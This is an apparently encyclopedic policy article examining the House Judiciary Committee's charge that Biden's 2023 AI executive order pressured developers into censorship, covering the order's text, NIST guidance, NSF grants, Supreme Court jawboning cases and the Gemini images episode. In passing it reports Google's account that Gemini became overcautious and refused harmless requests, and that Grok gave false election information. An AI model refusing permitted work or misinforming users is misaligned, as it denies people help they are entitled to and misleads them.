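# The House Judiciary Committee's charge that Biden's AI executive order was censorship

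## The executive order and the committee's investigation

On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a long set of instructions to federal agencies about artificial intelligence. An executive order directs the executive branch and can bind private companies only where the Constitution or a statute gives the president power over them. In 2024 and 2025 Representative Jim Jordan of Ohio, who chairs the House Judiciary Committee, and the committee's Republican majority argued that the order and related federal work on bias, trustworthiness and misinformation pressed AI companies to censor lawful speech. The committee held a hearing, published a staff report in December 2024, and in March 2025 asked sixteen companies for their communications with the Biden administration. President Donald Trump had already revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

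Much of the dispute is about the legal question of which parts of the order told companies what to do and which gave instructions only to the government.

### What the order required

The order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), fills 36 pages of the Federal Register and covers subjects ranging from visas for researchers to patient safety in hospitals. In the opening paragraph, Biden lists disinformation, fraud, discrimination and bias among the harms that irresponsible use of AI could make worse. Almost every instruction after that goes to a cabinet secretary or agency head.

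The main exception is section 4.2, in which Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". He relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. The term covered models with broad training data, at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and a wide range of uses. Such a model also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to do so, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Biden gave three examples: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. These examples aren't exhaustive, but none of them concerns political speech or misinformation.

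Companies had to report their training runs and the security around them, who held the model's weights and how they were protected, and the results of red-team tests, which are structured attempts to find a system's flaws, often by attacking it. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical conditions, the duty applied to any model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second also had to report the clusters' existence, location and computing power. A cluster of that size running at full capacity would need 10^26 / 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach the general threshold for models, so the duty was aimed at developers working at the largest scale.

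Section 4.2 required companies to disclose information but gave the Commerce Department no power to approve a model, block its release or change its answers. The requirement to report red-team results came closest to regulating speech. The order's text in the Federal Register defines red-teaming to include the search for "harmful or discriminatory outputs", and the reports were to cover tests based on guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards. If NIST included tests for discriminatory output in that guidance, a large developer might have had to tell the government how its model did on them and what it had changed as a result. Until the guidance existed, companies had to report only on tests they had already run in a few areas: biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, self-replication, and "the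 use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events". The last phrase is vague and could be stretched to cover online influence campaigns.

Section 4.1 gave NIST 270 days to write guidelines for safe and trustworthy AI, with the stated aim of promoting "consensus industry standards". The work included a generative AI companion to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, benchmarks for dangerous capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, and procedures for red-teaming. These instructions bound NIST, but a company could ignore the guidelines without breaking any law.

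Section 4.3 complicates any claim that the guidance was purely voluntary. In it, Biden told the Secretary of Homeland Security to work the AI Risk Management Framework into safety guidelines for owners and operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems. Within 240 days of the guidelines being completed, White House officials were to coordinate steps to "mandate such guidelines, or appropriate portions thereof", through regulation or other means. Voluntary guidance could therefore have become binding on infrastructure operators, but agencies would still have had to use regulatory powers they held under other laws. In section 4.2, Biden also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models, and those requirements would also have taken effect only after a rulemaking.

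Section 4.5 dealt with synthetic content, meaning text, images, audio or video that an algorithm has generated or heavily altered. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 240 days to report on ways to trace where content came from, and to label synthetic content (by watermarking, for instance) and detect it. The report was also to cover ways to prevent generative AI from producing child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent, the only outputs the section proposed to stop. Guidance on tools for authenticating content and detecting synthetic content would follow, and then instructions to agencies on labelling the government's own publications. The section did not require private companies to label anything, although the council that writes federal purchasing rules was to consider taking the guidance into account.

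In section 7.1 of the order, Biden told the Attorney General to coordinate agencies' enforcement of existing federal laws against discrimination involving AI, and to have the Justice Department's civil rights chief convene the heads of federal civil rights offices within 90 days. Their agenda included algorithmic discrimination, in which an automated system treats people differently without justification on grounds such as race or sex. The section also called for a report on AI in sentencing, parole, policing and prisons. The section created no new offence, and a company with a discriminatory hiring tool already risked liability under older statutes. In the order's broader statement of policy, Biden called it necessary to "hold those developing and deploying AI accountable" to standards against unlawful discrimination and abuse. That sentence imposed no duty on companies, but it showed agencies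 the approach Biden favoured.

### The pledges, the framework and the institute

Three other pieces of federal AI policy come up repeatedly in the dispute, and two of them are older than the order.

The voluntary commitments were pledges to the Biden White House that no statute required companies to make. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test models for security risks before release, develop ways of marking AI-generated content, and prioritize research on societal risks, including harmful bias and discrimination.

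The AI Risk Management Framework is NIST's general guidance on identifying and reducing the risks of AI systems. NIST published it in January 2023, nine months before the order, and added the generative AI companion in July 2024. In section 278h-1 of title 15 of the U.S. Code, Congress instructed NIST's director to work to develop, within two years of 1 January 2021, "a voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy artificial intelligence systems". Congress wanted common definitions for aspects of trustworthiness, including fairness, bias, ethics, safety, privacy and security. It separately gave NIST the mission of supporting standards "by which to test for bias" in training data and applications. Under the same section, the framework may not require the use of particular technology products.

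According to the notes in the U.S. Code, the provision came from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, one division of a larger defence bill. Congress enacted that bill on 1 January 2021, nineteen days before Biden took office, by overriding a veto from President Trump that was unrelated to the AI provisions. NIST's work on bias therefore can't have begun as a Biden initiative. The statute doesn't show how officials later used the framework, including whether they pressured companies to adopt it.

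The Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute inside NIST in November 2023, days after Biden signed the order, to test advanced models and develop methods for evaluating them. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to their models before and after release. These agreements were voluntary, and the institute had no power to license models or punish developers.

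### From social media to AI

The committee's work on AI grew out of its investigation of social media. After Republicans won control of the House, they created the Select Subcommittee on the Weaponization of the Federal Government in January 2023, with Jordan as its chair. It was part of the Judiciary Committee until January 2025, and in early 2024 it had twelve Republican members and nine Democrats. In February 2023 the Judiciary Committee subpoenaed technology companies for their communications with the executive branch, according to its *Chairman Jordan Demands Documents of Renewed Big Tech and FBI Outreach* (2024). It was investigating whether officials had "coerced or colluded with" companies to suppress lawful posts.

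When the subcommittee met on 6 February 2024, Jordan presented AI as the next step in that history. His opening statement, in the transcript of the House Judiciary Committee's *Hearing on the Weaponization of the Federal Government* (2024), discusses Twitter first, then White House complaints to Facebook and YouTube, and then internal Amazon emails about pressure over books. Jordan said Facebook and YouTube gave way because they needed good relations with the White House on other policy decisions, which he called "coercion."

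In the AI part of the statement, Jordan targeted the National Science Foundation's grants to universities and nonprofit groups for tools to detect misinformation, not the executive order. One grant went to WiseDex, a University of Michigan project whose pitch to the foundation included the phrase "externalizing the difficult responsibility of censorship". The worry was that governments or platforms would use AI to remove large numbers of people's posts in real time. The committee later turned to a separate concern, whether the government shapes what a chatbot will write. Representative Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, did submit the order's text for the record that day, along with two Congressional Research Service reports on it.

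Stacey Plaskett, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, complained that this was the sixth hearing with the same title and topic, and that the majority had given almost no notice of its subject. She put into the record a dozen poems that ChatGPT had written on request, each praising a different member of Congress as the best politician in the country. Eleven of the twelve were Republicans, including Jordan. Presumably she meant to show that the chatbot would flatter either party.

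The subcommittee released an interim report on the science foundation's grants the same month. On 2 March 2024, Jordan extended the inquiry to the output of a generative model when he wrote to Alphabet, Google's parent company, about Gemini, whose historically inaccurate images of people had caused an outcry in February. In April he wrote to Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, the Attorney General and the FBI director, asking for records of the government's recent contacts with technology companies.

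On 18 December 2024, a month before Biden left office, the committee published its interim staff report "Censorship's Next Frontier", which argued that the administration's AI policies, including the order, amounted to pressure on developers to censor. In *Reining in the censorship industrial complex in the age of AI*, Representative Harriet Hageman, a Wyoming Republican on the subcommittee, treats it as a follow-up to the February report. In her account, the grants and the order are part of one federal effort to control speech.

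### The March 2025 letters

On 13 March 2025, seven weeks after Trump revoked the order, Jordan wrote to the sixteen companies that had signed the voluntary commitments: Adobe, Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. He asked each for all its documents and communications with the Biden administration on content moderation and suppression, according to the committee's announcement, which the Benton Institute reproduced as *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies*. The stated purpose was to inform legislation. The request covered the period from January 2020, a year before Biden took office, to 20 January 2025, and the companies had until 27 March to answer. The request included communications about limiting "harmful bias"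 and "algorithmic discrimination", as Engadget reported in *House GOP subpoenas tech companies over AI 'censorship pressure' from Biden administration*.

Engadget's headline and a Verge story by Tina Nguyen, *House GOP subpoenas Big Tech for evidence that Biden made AI woke*, wrongly describe Jordan's requests as subpoenas. A company can decline a request by letter, whereas a subpoena carries a legal duty to comply, backed by contempt proceedings. The House Judiciary Committee's *Letters*, a running list of its correspondence, records subpoenas to eight companies about foreign censorship on 26 February 2025 and a subpoena to Alphabet about censorship and the Biden administration on 6 March, but lists the sixteen entries for 13 March as letters "for information". Bloomberg's Billy House (2025) also reported letters in *Key House Republican Pushes Apple, Microsoft in Online Censorship Fight*.

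How the companies responded is not publicly known. As of late July 2026, the committee's list included no follow-up to the March 2025 request, such as a second letter, a subpoena to enforce it or a threat of contempt, though it included such steps for other inquiries. A search also found no report or document release based on the replies. But the list is incomplete, so a follow-up may be missing from it. For example, it omits Jordan's November 2025 subpoena of OpenAI, which Bloomberg Government reported in *Key House Republican Presses OpenAI's CEO Over Foreign Rules* (2025). Companies may also have answered in private, or the committee may be holding material for later.

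The OpenAI subpoena concerned the company's dealings with foreign regulators, including those in the European Union, Britain and Brazil, and the committee's published work has also shifted toward foreign regulation. In a March 2026 letter to Apple, the House Judiciary Committee (2026) cited two of its own staff reports on European censorship, from July 2025 and February 2026. The same day, Jordan wrote to ten companies, including OpenAI and xAI, to remind them that the committee's subpoenas covered communications with foreign officials. The companies had already handed over thousands of documents in that inquiry, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Chairman Jordan Probes EU Bureaucrats Hiding Efforts to Censor American Speech* (2026). The December 2024 report remains the committee's fullest public statement of its charge against Biden's order.

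## The committee's case that the order was censorship

In its December 2024 report, the committee warned that governments and platforms could use AI to find and suppress people's posts far faster than human moderators can. It also warned that developers could build censorship into the models themselves, through training data or rules for what a model may write. The committee's complaint about the executive order concerns this second threat, while its complaint about National Science Foundation grants concerns tools for policing posts.

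Censorship inside a model would be harder to notice than the removal of a post, which the person who wrote it can often discover. In the House Judiciary Committee's transcript of the February 2024 hearing, Representative Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, says of algorithms that "you don't really get to see what was filtered." Someone who asks a chatbot about a disputed subject gets an answer with no sign of what the developer left out of the training data or why.

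### How voluntary guidance could work as a command

Biden didn't tell developers to suppress political speech, so the committee had to explain how voluntary guidance could change what companies' models wrote. Its explanation starts with social media. Jordan's favourite example at the hearing was an email of 23 January 2021, three days into the administration, in which a White House official asked Twitter to get moving on removing a tweet by Robert F. Kennedy Jr. "ASAP". Kennedy wrote that the baseball player Hank Aaron's death was part of a wave of suspicious deaths after vaccination. Jordan called the tweet true. Norman Eisen, a Brookings Institution fellow and the only witness who defended the administration, cited New York Times reporting that the link to the vaccine was false. The tweet's accuracy matters less to the committee's argument than who sent the email, because the First Amendment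 also protects much false speech.

The committee also argued that "harmful bias", "equity" and "misinformation" have no settled meaning, so a company can't know when it has done enough about them. This worry is weak for uses of AI such as hiring, where a company can measure whether a program rejects qualified women more often than equally qualified men. It is fair for uses such as chatbots. To measure whether a chatbot's paragraph on immigration is biased, a company must first decide what a fair paragraph would say, and a nervous company may decide as it thinks its regulators would.

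Large developers had reason to be nervous. Alphabet, Amazon, Apple and Meta were defending federal antitrust suits in 2024, and technology companies depend on Washington for contracts and merger approvals. Jordan had already said that Facebook and YouTube gave way over posts because they needed the White House's goodwill on other matters. If companies behave that way, a request from a government with that much power over them works as a command, even if officials make no threat and the request is labeled voluntary.

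Complying also does a company little harm. Some users are annoyed when its model refuses to discuss a subject, but the company could suffer far more if the model embarrassed it in front of a regulator. And because no official has issued an order, the company has none to challenge in court.

This argument is about incentives, and it would apply to almost any request from an official to a regulated company, including a request to stop a model from helping hackers. To show that the pressure worked, the committee would need a case in which an official pressed for a change in a model's output and a developer made the change because of that pressure. Jordan asked the sixteen companies for their communications with the Biden administration in letters sent in March 2025, three months after the committee published its conclusion.

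### The timeline from 2021 to 2024

The committee supported its argument with a timeline of federal action on AI from 2021 to 2024. No entry is an instruction to censor. The case depends on reading the entries as successive steps by a government that defined good AI, collected promises from the companies, and then gave itself ways to check on them.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, lists fairness, "with harmful bias managed", among the characteristics of trustworthy AI. The committee objected that a federal agency had made a contested idea of fairness part of the official meaning of trustworthiness. Congress, however, had asked for a framework that covered fairness and bias. In the voluntary commitments of July 2023, the companies endorsed the goal of reducing bias, and officials could publicly hold them to it.

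The order followed in October 2023. The committee said that it opened the way to "direct government control of the AI market". That goes well beyond what Biden wrote, because the order gave no agency the power to approve or block a model. The claim is better supported as a prediction, since there was already a plan to make some voluntary safety guidance mandatory for critical infrastructure. Some members overstated the case badly. Representative Thomas Massie said at the hearing that the administration was "literally trying to ban math and powerful computers", but the order banned neither.

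NIST's generative AI profile of July 2024 lists harmful bias and threats to "information integrity", which include misinformation, among the risks for developers to manage. The profile is the committee's best textual evidence because it comes closest, of the documents in the timeline, to a content policy for chatbots, although following it was voluntary.

A month later, the AI Safety Institute reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave the government early access to their models. The committee objected to this access because an agency that sees a model before its release can object to it before the public does. If the developer then retrains the model, no outsider can compare the two versions. The same access also lets the institute test whether a model would help with weapons or cyberattacks before it reaches people who would misuse it, so the strength of the committee's objection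 depends on what the institute tests for.

### Models as protected speech

The committee's charge of censorship depends on its premise that the First Amendment covers what a developer does when it builds a model. The government can't tell a newspaper editor which articles to run, and the committee treated a developer's choices about training data and outputs as the same kind of editorial judgement. The argument doesn't require chatbots to have rights, because the right belongs to the company that made the chatbot. On this view, government pressure on those choices is pressure on speech, even if nobody's post is taken down.

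The premise also applies to developers whose choices the committee dislikes. If a company decides for its own reasons to train a cautious or left-leaning model, that is editorial judgement too, and Congress has no more right to correct it than Biden had.

Greg Lukianoff, who runs the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a nonpartisan group that litigates free-speech cases, gave the fullest statement of the free-speech worry. In *Greg Lukianoff testimony before the House Judiciary Committee, February 6, 2024*, Lukianoff (2024) warned that a "regulatory panic" could leave a small number of Americans deciding which "speech, ideas, and even questions" everyone else may have, in the name of safety or alignment. His concern was knowledge as much as rights. He argued that people get closer to the truth by testing one another's claims, which works only if many people can do the testing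 and ideas that look wrong stay in circulation. AI could speed this up, as the printing press did, but if only a few models survive, it could also produce "a massive body of purported official facts" that nobody has good reason to trust.

Lukianoff thought heavy regulation would cause that second outcome. Rules that only large companies could afford to follow would leave a few firms in control, with the government's approval, and officials who wanted to shape what people read would have fewer companies to pressure. Lukianoff proposed decentralized development, with many competing models.

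Lukianoff's testimony only partly supports the committee's case. When Massie asked about the order, Lukianoff said that parts of it were good, but that overall it took for granted "that hate speech should be something that is regulated." The order has no section on hate speech. The closest provision is in section 10.1, where Biden asked for recommendations to federal agencies on safeguards against "discriminatory, misleading, inflammatory, unsafe, or deceptive outputs" from generative AI. Words like "inflammatory" are as vague as Lukianoff feared, but the recommendations were for the government's own use of AI.

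Lukianoff also told the subcommittee that the bias already in the models was the greatest concern, and attributed it to the people who program them, mostly graduates of elite colleges. His explanation differs from the committee's. If the models lean left because of who builds them, they would probably have done so without the order, and revoking it wouldn't remove the bias.

### The National Science Foundation's grants

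The committee had made its case about AI and people's posts in the interim report it released on the day of the hearing. The report was about the National Science Foundation, a federal agency that funds university research. In September 2021 the foundation gave twelve teams $750,000 each to work on "Trust & Authenticity in Communication Systems", a research track called Track F. Katelynn Richardson, a reporter for the Daily Caller News Foundation who had covered the grants, testified that six teams advanced in 2022 with another $5 million. If each of the six got $5 million, the second round came to $30 million. Adding the first round's $9 million makes $39 million, which is consistent with the nearly $40 million that The Washington Times (2024) took from the House investigators.

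The investigators looked closely at four projects, which received $13 million in total. The University of Wisconsin-Madison received $5.75 million for CourseCorrect, a dashboard that helps journalists find networks where misinformation is spreading. Its early topics included vaccine hesitancy and doubts about elections. The technology group Meedan, which matched millions of posts to "misinformation narratives", got the same amount. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Michigan got $750,000 each.

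The committee's best quotation comes from the pitch for WiseDex, Michigan's project. The researchers offered to make hard decisions about posts for the platforms, which they themselves called "externalizing the difficult responsibility of censorship." In House Judiciary Committee's *Biden's AI plan to censor you revealed* (2024), a press article that the committee reposted, the reporter interprets the pitch as a plan to hand moderation decisions to government officials, though the quoted words don't mention the government. The project combined AI with "the wisdom of crowds" to help flag posts, according to the Washington Examiner's *House weaponization panel subpoenas National Science Foundation over misinformation research* (2024), and it failed to win second-phase funding.

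The Massachusetts researchers caused the most anger at the hearing. Their proposal singled out military veterans, older adults and rural and indigenous communities as especially vulnerable to misinformation, and called reactive content moderation "too slow and ineffective." Representative Greg Steube, a Florida Republican and a veteran, took this to mean that the researchers thought veterans were too dumb to think for themselves. But the tool they were building, Search Lit, was meant to help students recognize misinformation, and a teaching aid doesn't remove anyone's posts, even if it is condescending or politically slanted.

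A University of Washington researcher funded by a different programme told a foundation official that countering disinformation is "inherently political" and ultimately amounts to censorship. The committee also obtained emails about how the foundation handled the press. Richardson testified that after the first questions about the grants, officials advised the research teams to stress that their work was "pro-democracy", and later considered taking videos about the projects off YouTube. Hageman quotes the committee as calling this a "years-long, intentional effort" to hide the foundation's role. As Richardson described them, the emails show an agency trying to avoid scrutiny, but they are poor evidence of what the tools did.

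Lee Fang, an independent journalist who had reported on Twitter's internal documents, gave the subcommittee examples of AI already being used to monitor online speech. He described Logically, a British firm that had held government contracts to fight misinformation during the pandemic and boasted of a partnership with Facebook to suppress and label posts automatically. The drug company Moderna had used an AI service to monitor discussion of vaccines across 150 million websites. These cases illustrate the danger of large-scale censorship more concretely than the grants do, but several involve private companies acting for private clients, which the First Amendment doesn't restrain.

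Representative Darrell Issa, a California Republican, tried to get Fang to agree that the grants themselves abridged free speech. Fang said only that "the potential is there", and that evidence of the programmes being used to censor Americans would settle the question.

A spokesperson for the foundation told the Washington Examiner that it "does not engage in censorship" and plays no part in setting content rules, and that Congress had directed it to fund research on technologies such as deepfakes. The foundation had also told a Senate committee, "We do not regulate any content". Vote Smart's *Sen. Cruz Demands Answers on Taxpayer-Funded Censorship* reproduces a question from Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, that quotes this testimony. The foundation was denying that it censored anyone directly, but the committee had accused it of paying others to build the means of censorship. Its defence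 against that accusation was that it was funding research.

Eisen took a similar view after a quick read of the interim report, and said much of its evidence described legitimate sponsorship of science. Three Democrats on the House Science Committee defended the university researchers more sharply in *Ranking Members Lofgren, Foushee, and Stevens React to Republican Judiciary Committee Targeting* (2024), a statement from the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee. They said that the scientists, some of them students, had faced intimidation by the Judiciary Committee and death threats from online mobs, and compared the inquiry to earlier Republican attacks on climate scientists. These objections concern the investigation's harm to researchers and have little bearing on the wording of the WiseDex pitch.

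Nobody at the hearing identified a post that a platform had removed because of one of the four tools, and the article the committee reposted says it was unclear whether any tool was finished or would be adopted. Jordan subpoenaed the foundation's internal records the same day. The Federalist, a conservative outlet, reported in *After Trump's Election, Several NSF-Funded Censorship Tools Go Missing* (2025) that several of the tools disappeared from view after the election.

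### European rules and the committee's recommendations

The committee also charged that Biden's officials were importing European rules. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, places binding duties on companies that sell AI in Europe. If American agencies matched their guidance to it, developers would have good reason to build one model to the stricter standard, and Americans would live under rules that Congress had never voted on. The order gives this charge little support. In section 11, Biden told the State Department to encourage allies to back voluntary commitments like those the American companies had made. That would have sent American policy abroad, although such cooperation can also bring foreign ideas to the United States.

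The committee made four recommendations to Congress. It wanted to keep federal officials out of private decisions about algorithms and training data where these concern misinformation or bias, end federal funding for research and programmes connected with censorship, and ban work with foreign bodies on AI rules that would lead to censorship at home. It also urged Congress to avoid needless regulation of AI, because regulation gives officials leverage over companies. In the committee's account, companies obey informal requests because they fear formal powers, so fewer formal powers should mean fewer effective requests. The first recommendation is harder to reconcile with existing law, because Congress gave NIST the job of supporting standards to test training data for bias.

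Republicans on the subcommittee had already brought two bills to the February hearing. Massie's one-page bill would have barred federal grants for disinformation research, including Track F. The Censorship Accountability Act, from Hageman and Representative Dan Bishop of North Carolina, would have made federal employees personally liable for violating Americans' First Amendment rights. People can already sue state and local officials for such violations under section 1983 of title 42, a civil rights statute that doesn't cover federal employees. Under the bill, a company or user who believed that an official had pressured an AI developer could have sued that official, but would still have had to prove the pressure.

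## The replies, and the evidence on coercion and speech

Defenders of the order can accept that AI could become a tool of censorship and still reject the committee's charge. They can point out that Biden required developers only to disclose information, relied on existing civil rights law, and left most of the guidance optional. On this view, the committee judged the order by a few phrases about bias and misinformation, when the policy was mostly about security and unlawful treatment.

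Norman Eisen made the legal version of this argument at the February 2024 hearing. According to the House Judiciary Committee's transcript, he said the First Amendment lets officials tell AI providers their views about "safety or other concerns", use AI themselves and fund research on it. He pointed out that the Supreme Court had let officials keep contacting social media companies while it considered *Missouri v. Biden*, a suit over pressure to remove posts. But the order was temporary, and the Court had not yet ruled on the case.

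Most Democrats at the hearing barely discussed AI and talked instead about Donald Trump's plans for a second term, including his threats to prosecute opponents. Representative Dan Bishop took this to mean that they saw no substance in the issue. Stacey Plaskett did say in closing that such hearings frighten off people who protect the country from cyberattacks. Representative Dan Goldman of New York went furthest, claiming that the committee had interviewed more than 30 witnesses and that every one had denied that the government coerced, pressured or threatened a social media company. Representative Kat Cammack, a Florida Republican, replied that she had emails, including one in which a White House official demanded that Twitter take down a parody of Biden's granddaughter. Goldman's claim was too broad, because a demand like that is pressure in the ordinary sense, even if it contains no threat.

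In August, House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2024) wrote to Jordan with a more specific complaint. They raised false election information from Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X, and a post by Musk that had 98 million views and appeared to break X's own rules on manipulated media. Jordan had written to Google's chief executive that same month. The contrast in how he treated the two companies suggests that his inquiry was selective, but it doesn't rebut his charge against the administration.

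Greg Lukianoff, the free-speech advocate who had approved of parts of the order, was puzzled that Democrats didn't want limits on "jawboning", government pressure on companies to suppress speech. He argued that anyone who fears how the next president might use that power should want courts to restrain it now.

### What NIST asked developers to do

The committee's textual case rests largely on NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), the generative AI profile published that July. The committee quoted two of the profile's suggested actions. One is to use tools that "identify patterns associated with misinformation or manipulation". The other is for developers to analyse a model's output for "harmful content, potential misinformation", and material related to weapons or intimate images made without consent.

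The first phrase looks less alarming in its full sentence, which is mainly about provenance, meaning where digital content came from and whether anyone has altered it. The same tools are meant to detect anomalies in data and check digital signatures. A news agency could use them to find out whether a photograph is genuine. They could also help someone track disfavoured claims, but NIST doesn't suggest that use.

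The second phrase is closer to what the committee feared because it concerns what a model writes. But NIST suggests only that developers analyse the output, and does not say what they should do about anything they find. In the same group of actions, it also suggests that they compare outputs with their own organisation's guidelines and risk tolerance. A company that wanted its chatbot to argue freely about vaccines or elections could write that into its guidelines and still follow the profile.

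A third suggestion is better evidence for the committee than either of these. NIST advises developers to use content filters "to prevent the generation of inappropriate, harmful, false, illegal, or violent content". Such filters stop a model from producing something, and "inappropriate" and "false" cover a great deal of lawful speech. NIST labels each action with the risks it addresses, and for this one it lists information integrity, harmful bias, hateful or violent content, and obscene content. It doesn't list confabulation, its term for a model's confident invention of facts. This suggests that "false" doesn't refer to dangerous errors such as invented facts in a medical summary.

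NIST's definition of the information integrity risk is also broad enough to cover most political speeches, since it includes content that "may not distinguish fact from opinion or fiction or acknowledge uncertainties". The agency concedes part of the committee's complaint about vague standards. It says in a footnote on bias that people can reasonably start from different baselines and so disagree about when a difference in how a model treats two groups counts as harm.

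Other passages point the opposite way. NIST lists the filtering of hate speech among the sources of bias that developers should look for in their training data. Removing too much text about race or religion may produce a model that handles those subjects badly, and NIST wanted developers to check for that. It also wanted them to preserve a model's ability to give accurate answers while they tested new ways of measuring risk.

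Parts of the profile did concern speech, more clearly than the order's defenders usually admit. Following it was voluntary, so whether it amounted to censorship depends on whether anyone in government made companies comply.

### Pressure and the law

The Supreme Court decided two cases on this kind of pressure in 2024. In *NRA v. Vullo*, decided on 30 May, the National Rifle Association had sued Maria Vullo, the former head of New York's financial regulator. The association alleged that Vullo told executives at the insurer Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if they stopped doing business with gun groups. The case was at an early stage, so the justices had to assume that this was true.

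They ruled unanimously for the association. Officials may criticise speech and try to persuade others to reject it, but they may not coerce a private company into punishing or suppressing it for them. A plaintiff has to describe conduct that a reasonable person could, in context, understand as a threat of adverse government action made to punish or suppress speech. Courts consider the official's words and tone, whether the official has regulatory power over the company, whether the company took the words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned bad consequences. An official can therefore coerce a company without issuing a formal order, which helps the committee's argument that the label "voluntary" doesn't rule out coercion.

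*Murthy v. Missouri*, the Supreme Court's name for *Missouri v. Biden*, shows how much evidence such a claim can need. Two states and five social media users had sued over officials' requests to remove posts about the pandemic and elections. On 26 June the Court ruled six to three that they lacked standing, the right to bring a case, which requires showing an injury that the defendant caused and a court could remedy. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that the plaintiffs had to connect a particular official's pressure to a particular platform's decision about their posts. The platforms had their own reasons to moderate, and some had tightened their rules before the officials contacted them. The plaintiffs also wanted an order against future conduct, so they had to show that the harm was likely to happen again.

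The Court sent the case back without deciding whether the government had coerced anyone. Three justices dissented and would have ruled for one of the users. *Murthy* therefore doesn't establish a First Amendment violation. It also doesn't vindicate the administration's conduct, although some of the administration's defenders implied that it did.

The committee's best evidence of a threat over AI is a promise by Jeff Zients, Biden's chief of staff, to use "every lever" to enforce the voluntary commitments. Axios (2023) reported a similar remark on the day the White House announced them, in which Zients spoke of "pulling every lever of the federal government to regulate and take action" and of working with Congress on legislation. This is strong language for a voluntary programme, and it came from one of the most powerful officials in the government.

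But the remark lacks several features that were important in *Vullo*. Zients named no company, no penalty and no speech he wanted suppressed. He was talking about a whole set of pledges, most of them about security, testing and openness, and the one on bias was a promise to prioritize research. He spoke as the companies' agreement was being made public, so the remark is poor evidence of why they signed. It could still have affected how they behaved afterwards if they took it as a threat.

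The government did have one way to enforce the companies' voluntary commitments. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), a law firm's analysis, notes that the announcement itself contained no means of enforcement. But the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and a company that broke a public promise might have to answer to the commission. That gives "enforce" a real legal meaning. This power would be hard to use against a chatbot's political answers, however, because none of the companies had promised that its chatbot would give particular ones.

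Two letters to Jordan make the committee's suspicion more plausible. In August 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that senior Biden officials had repeatedly pressed the company in 2021 to remove posts about Covid-19, including jokes. He called the pressure wrong but said the decisions to remove posts were Meta's own. In September 2025 Google's lawyers wrote that officials had pressed the company about pandemic videos that didn't break its rules. Both letters concern social media posts, and neither gives an example of an official asking for a change to an AI model. But they show that the administration was willing to pressure technology companies about lawful speech, so it was reasonable for Jordan to ask whether it had done the same with AI.

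Companies could also refuse the government's requests. Plaskett said the White House email about Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s tweet asked Twitter to begin a removal process, which didn't mean the tweet would come down. Jordan answered that such a request has a chilling effect even when it fails. He also accused Goldman of playing down censorship by saying that platforms acted on only 35 percent of the government's demands. Goldman called this a mischaracterisation. If the figure is roughly right, platforms felt able to turn down most requests, but it doesn't show why they agreed to the others.

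### Gemini's historical images

Gemini, Google's chatbot, is the committee's main example of a model producing distorted output. In February 2024 people asked it for pictures of historical figures, and the results included Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms. Google stopped the chatbot from making images of people. Jordan asked Alphabet for records in his letter of 2 March, and the committee wrote in its December report that federal efforts "may have caused" the images.

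Google had given its own explanation on 23 February. Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president responsible for the product, wrote that the company had tuned the image generator to show a range of people because users around the world might want that when they asked for a picture of football players or someone walking a dog. He said Google hadn't allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong, and that the model had also become more cautious than intended and refused some harmless requests. He didn't mention any request from the government.

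Google's explanation isn't decisive, because a company has reasons to leave the government out of such an account. But the rest of the evidence also favours it. Google publicly adopted the aim of avoiding "unfair bias" in 2018, during Trump's first term. OpenAI began making its image generator, DALL-E 2, show more varied people in July 2022, a year before the voluntary commitments and six months before NIST's framework. Developers were evidently trying to solve this problem without a push from the order. NIST's generative AI profile can't have caused the Gemini images, because it came out five months after them.

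That leaves the framework, the commitments and the order as possible causes. To connect federal policy with Google's decisions, the committee quoted an interview in which a Google employee said that outside testing was the only voluntary commitment the company was not already meeting. This is some evidence that the commitments changed Google's practice, and the change could have involved bias. JD Supra, a legal publishing site, describes the testing as covering unintended use, societal risks and national security, and the companies counted harmful bias among the societal risks.

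The employee's answer is still a problem for the committee. If Google was already meeting the other commitments, its work on bias was under way before it signed. The remaining possibility is that outside testers complained about a lack of diversity and Google overcorrected. The committee didn't identify any such tester, complaint or resulting change. Outside testing would also be an odd cause of the failure, since a tester who asked for a picture of a German soldier in 1943 could have warned Google about it.

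The closest thing to a documented case of officials changing a chatbot's answers involves Grok. In August 2024 the chief election officials of several states asked Musk to fix the chatbot after it gave users false information about ballot deadlines. X then changed Grok to send people with election questions to Vote.gov, a government website. The mechanism the committee describes, in which officials make a request and a model's output changes, can therefore work in practice. But the case is not evidence about Biden's order. The request came from state officials, who made it publicly and were complaining about incorrect deadlines that could have kept people from getting on the ballot or voting.

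### The ChatGPT poems

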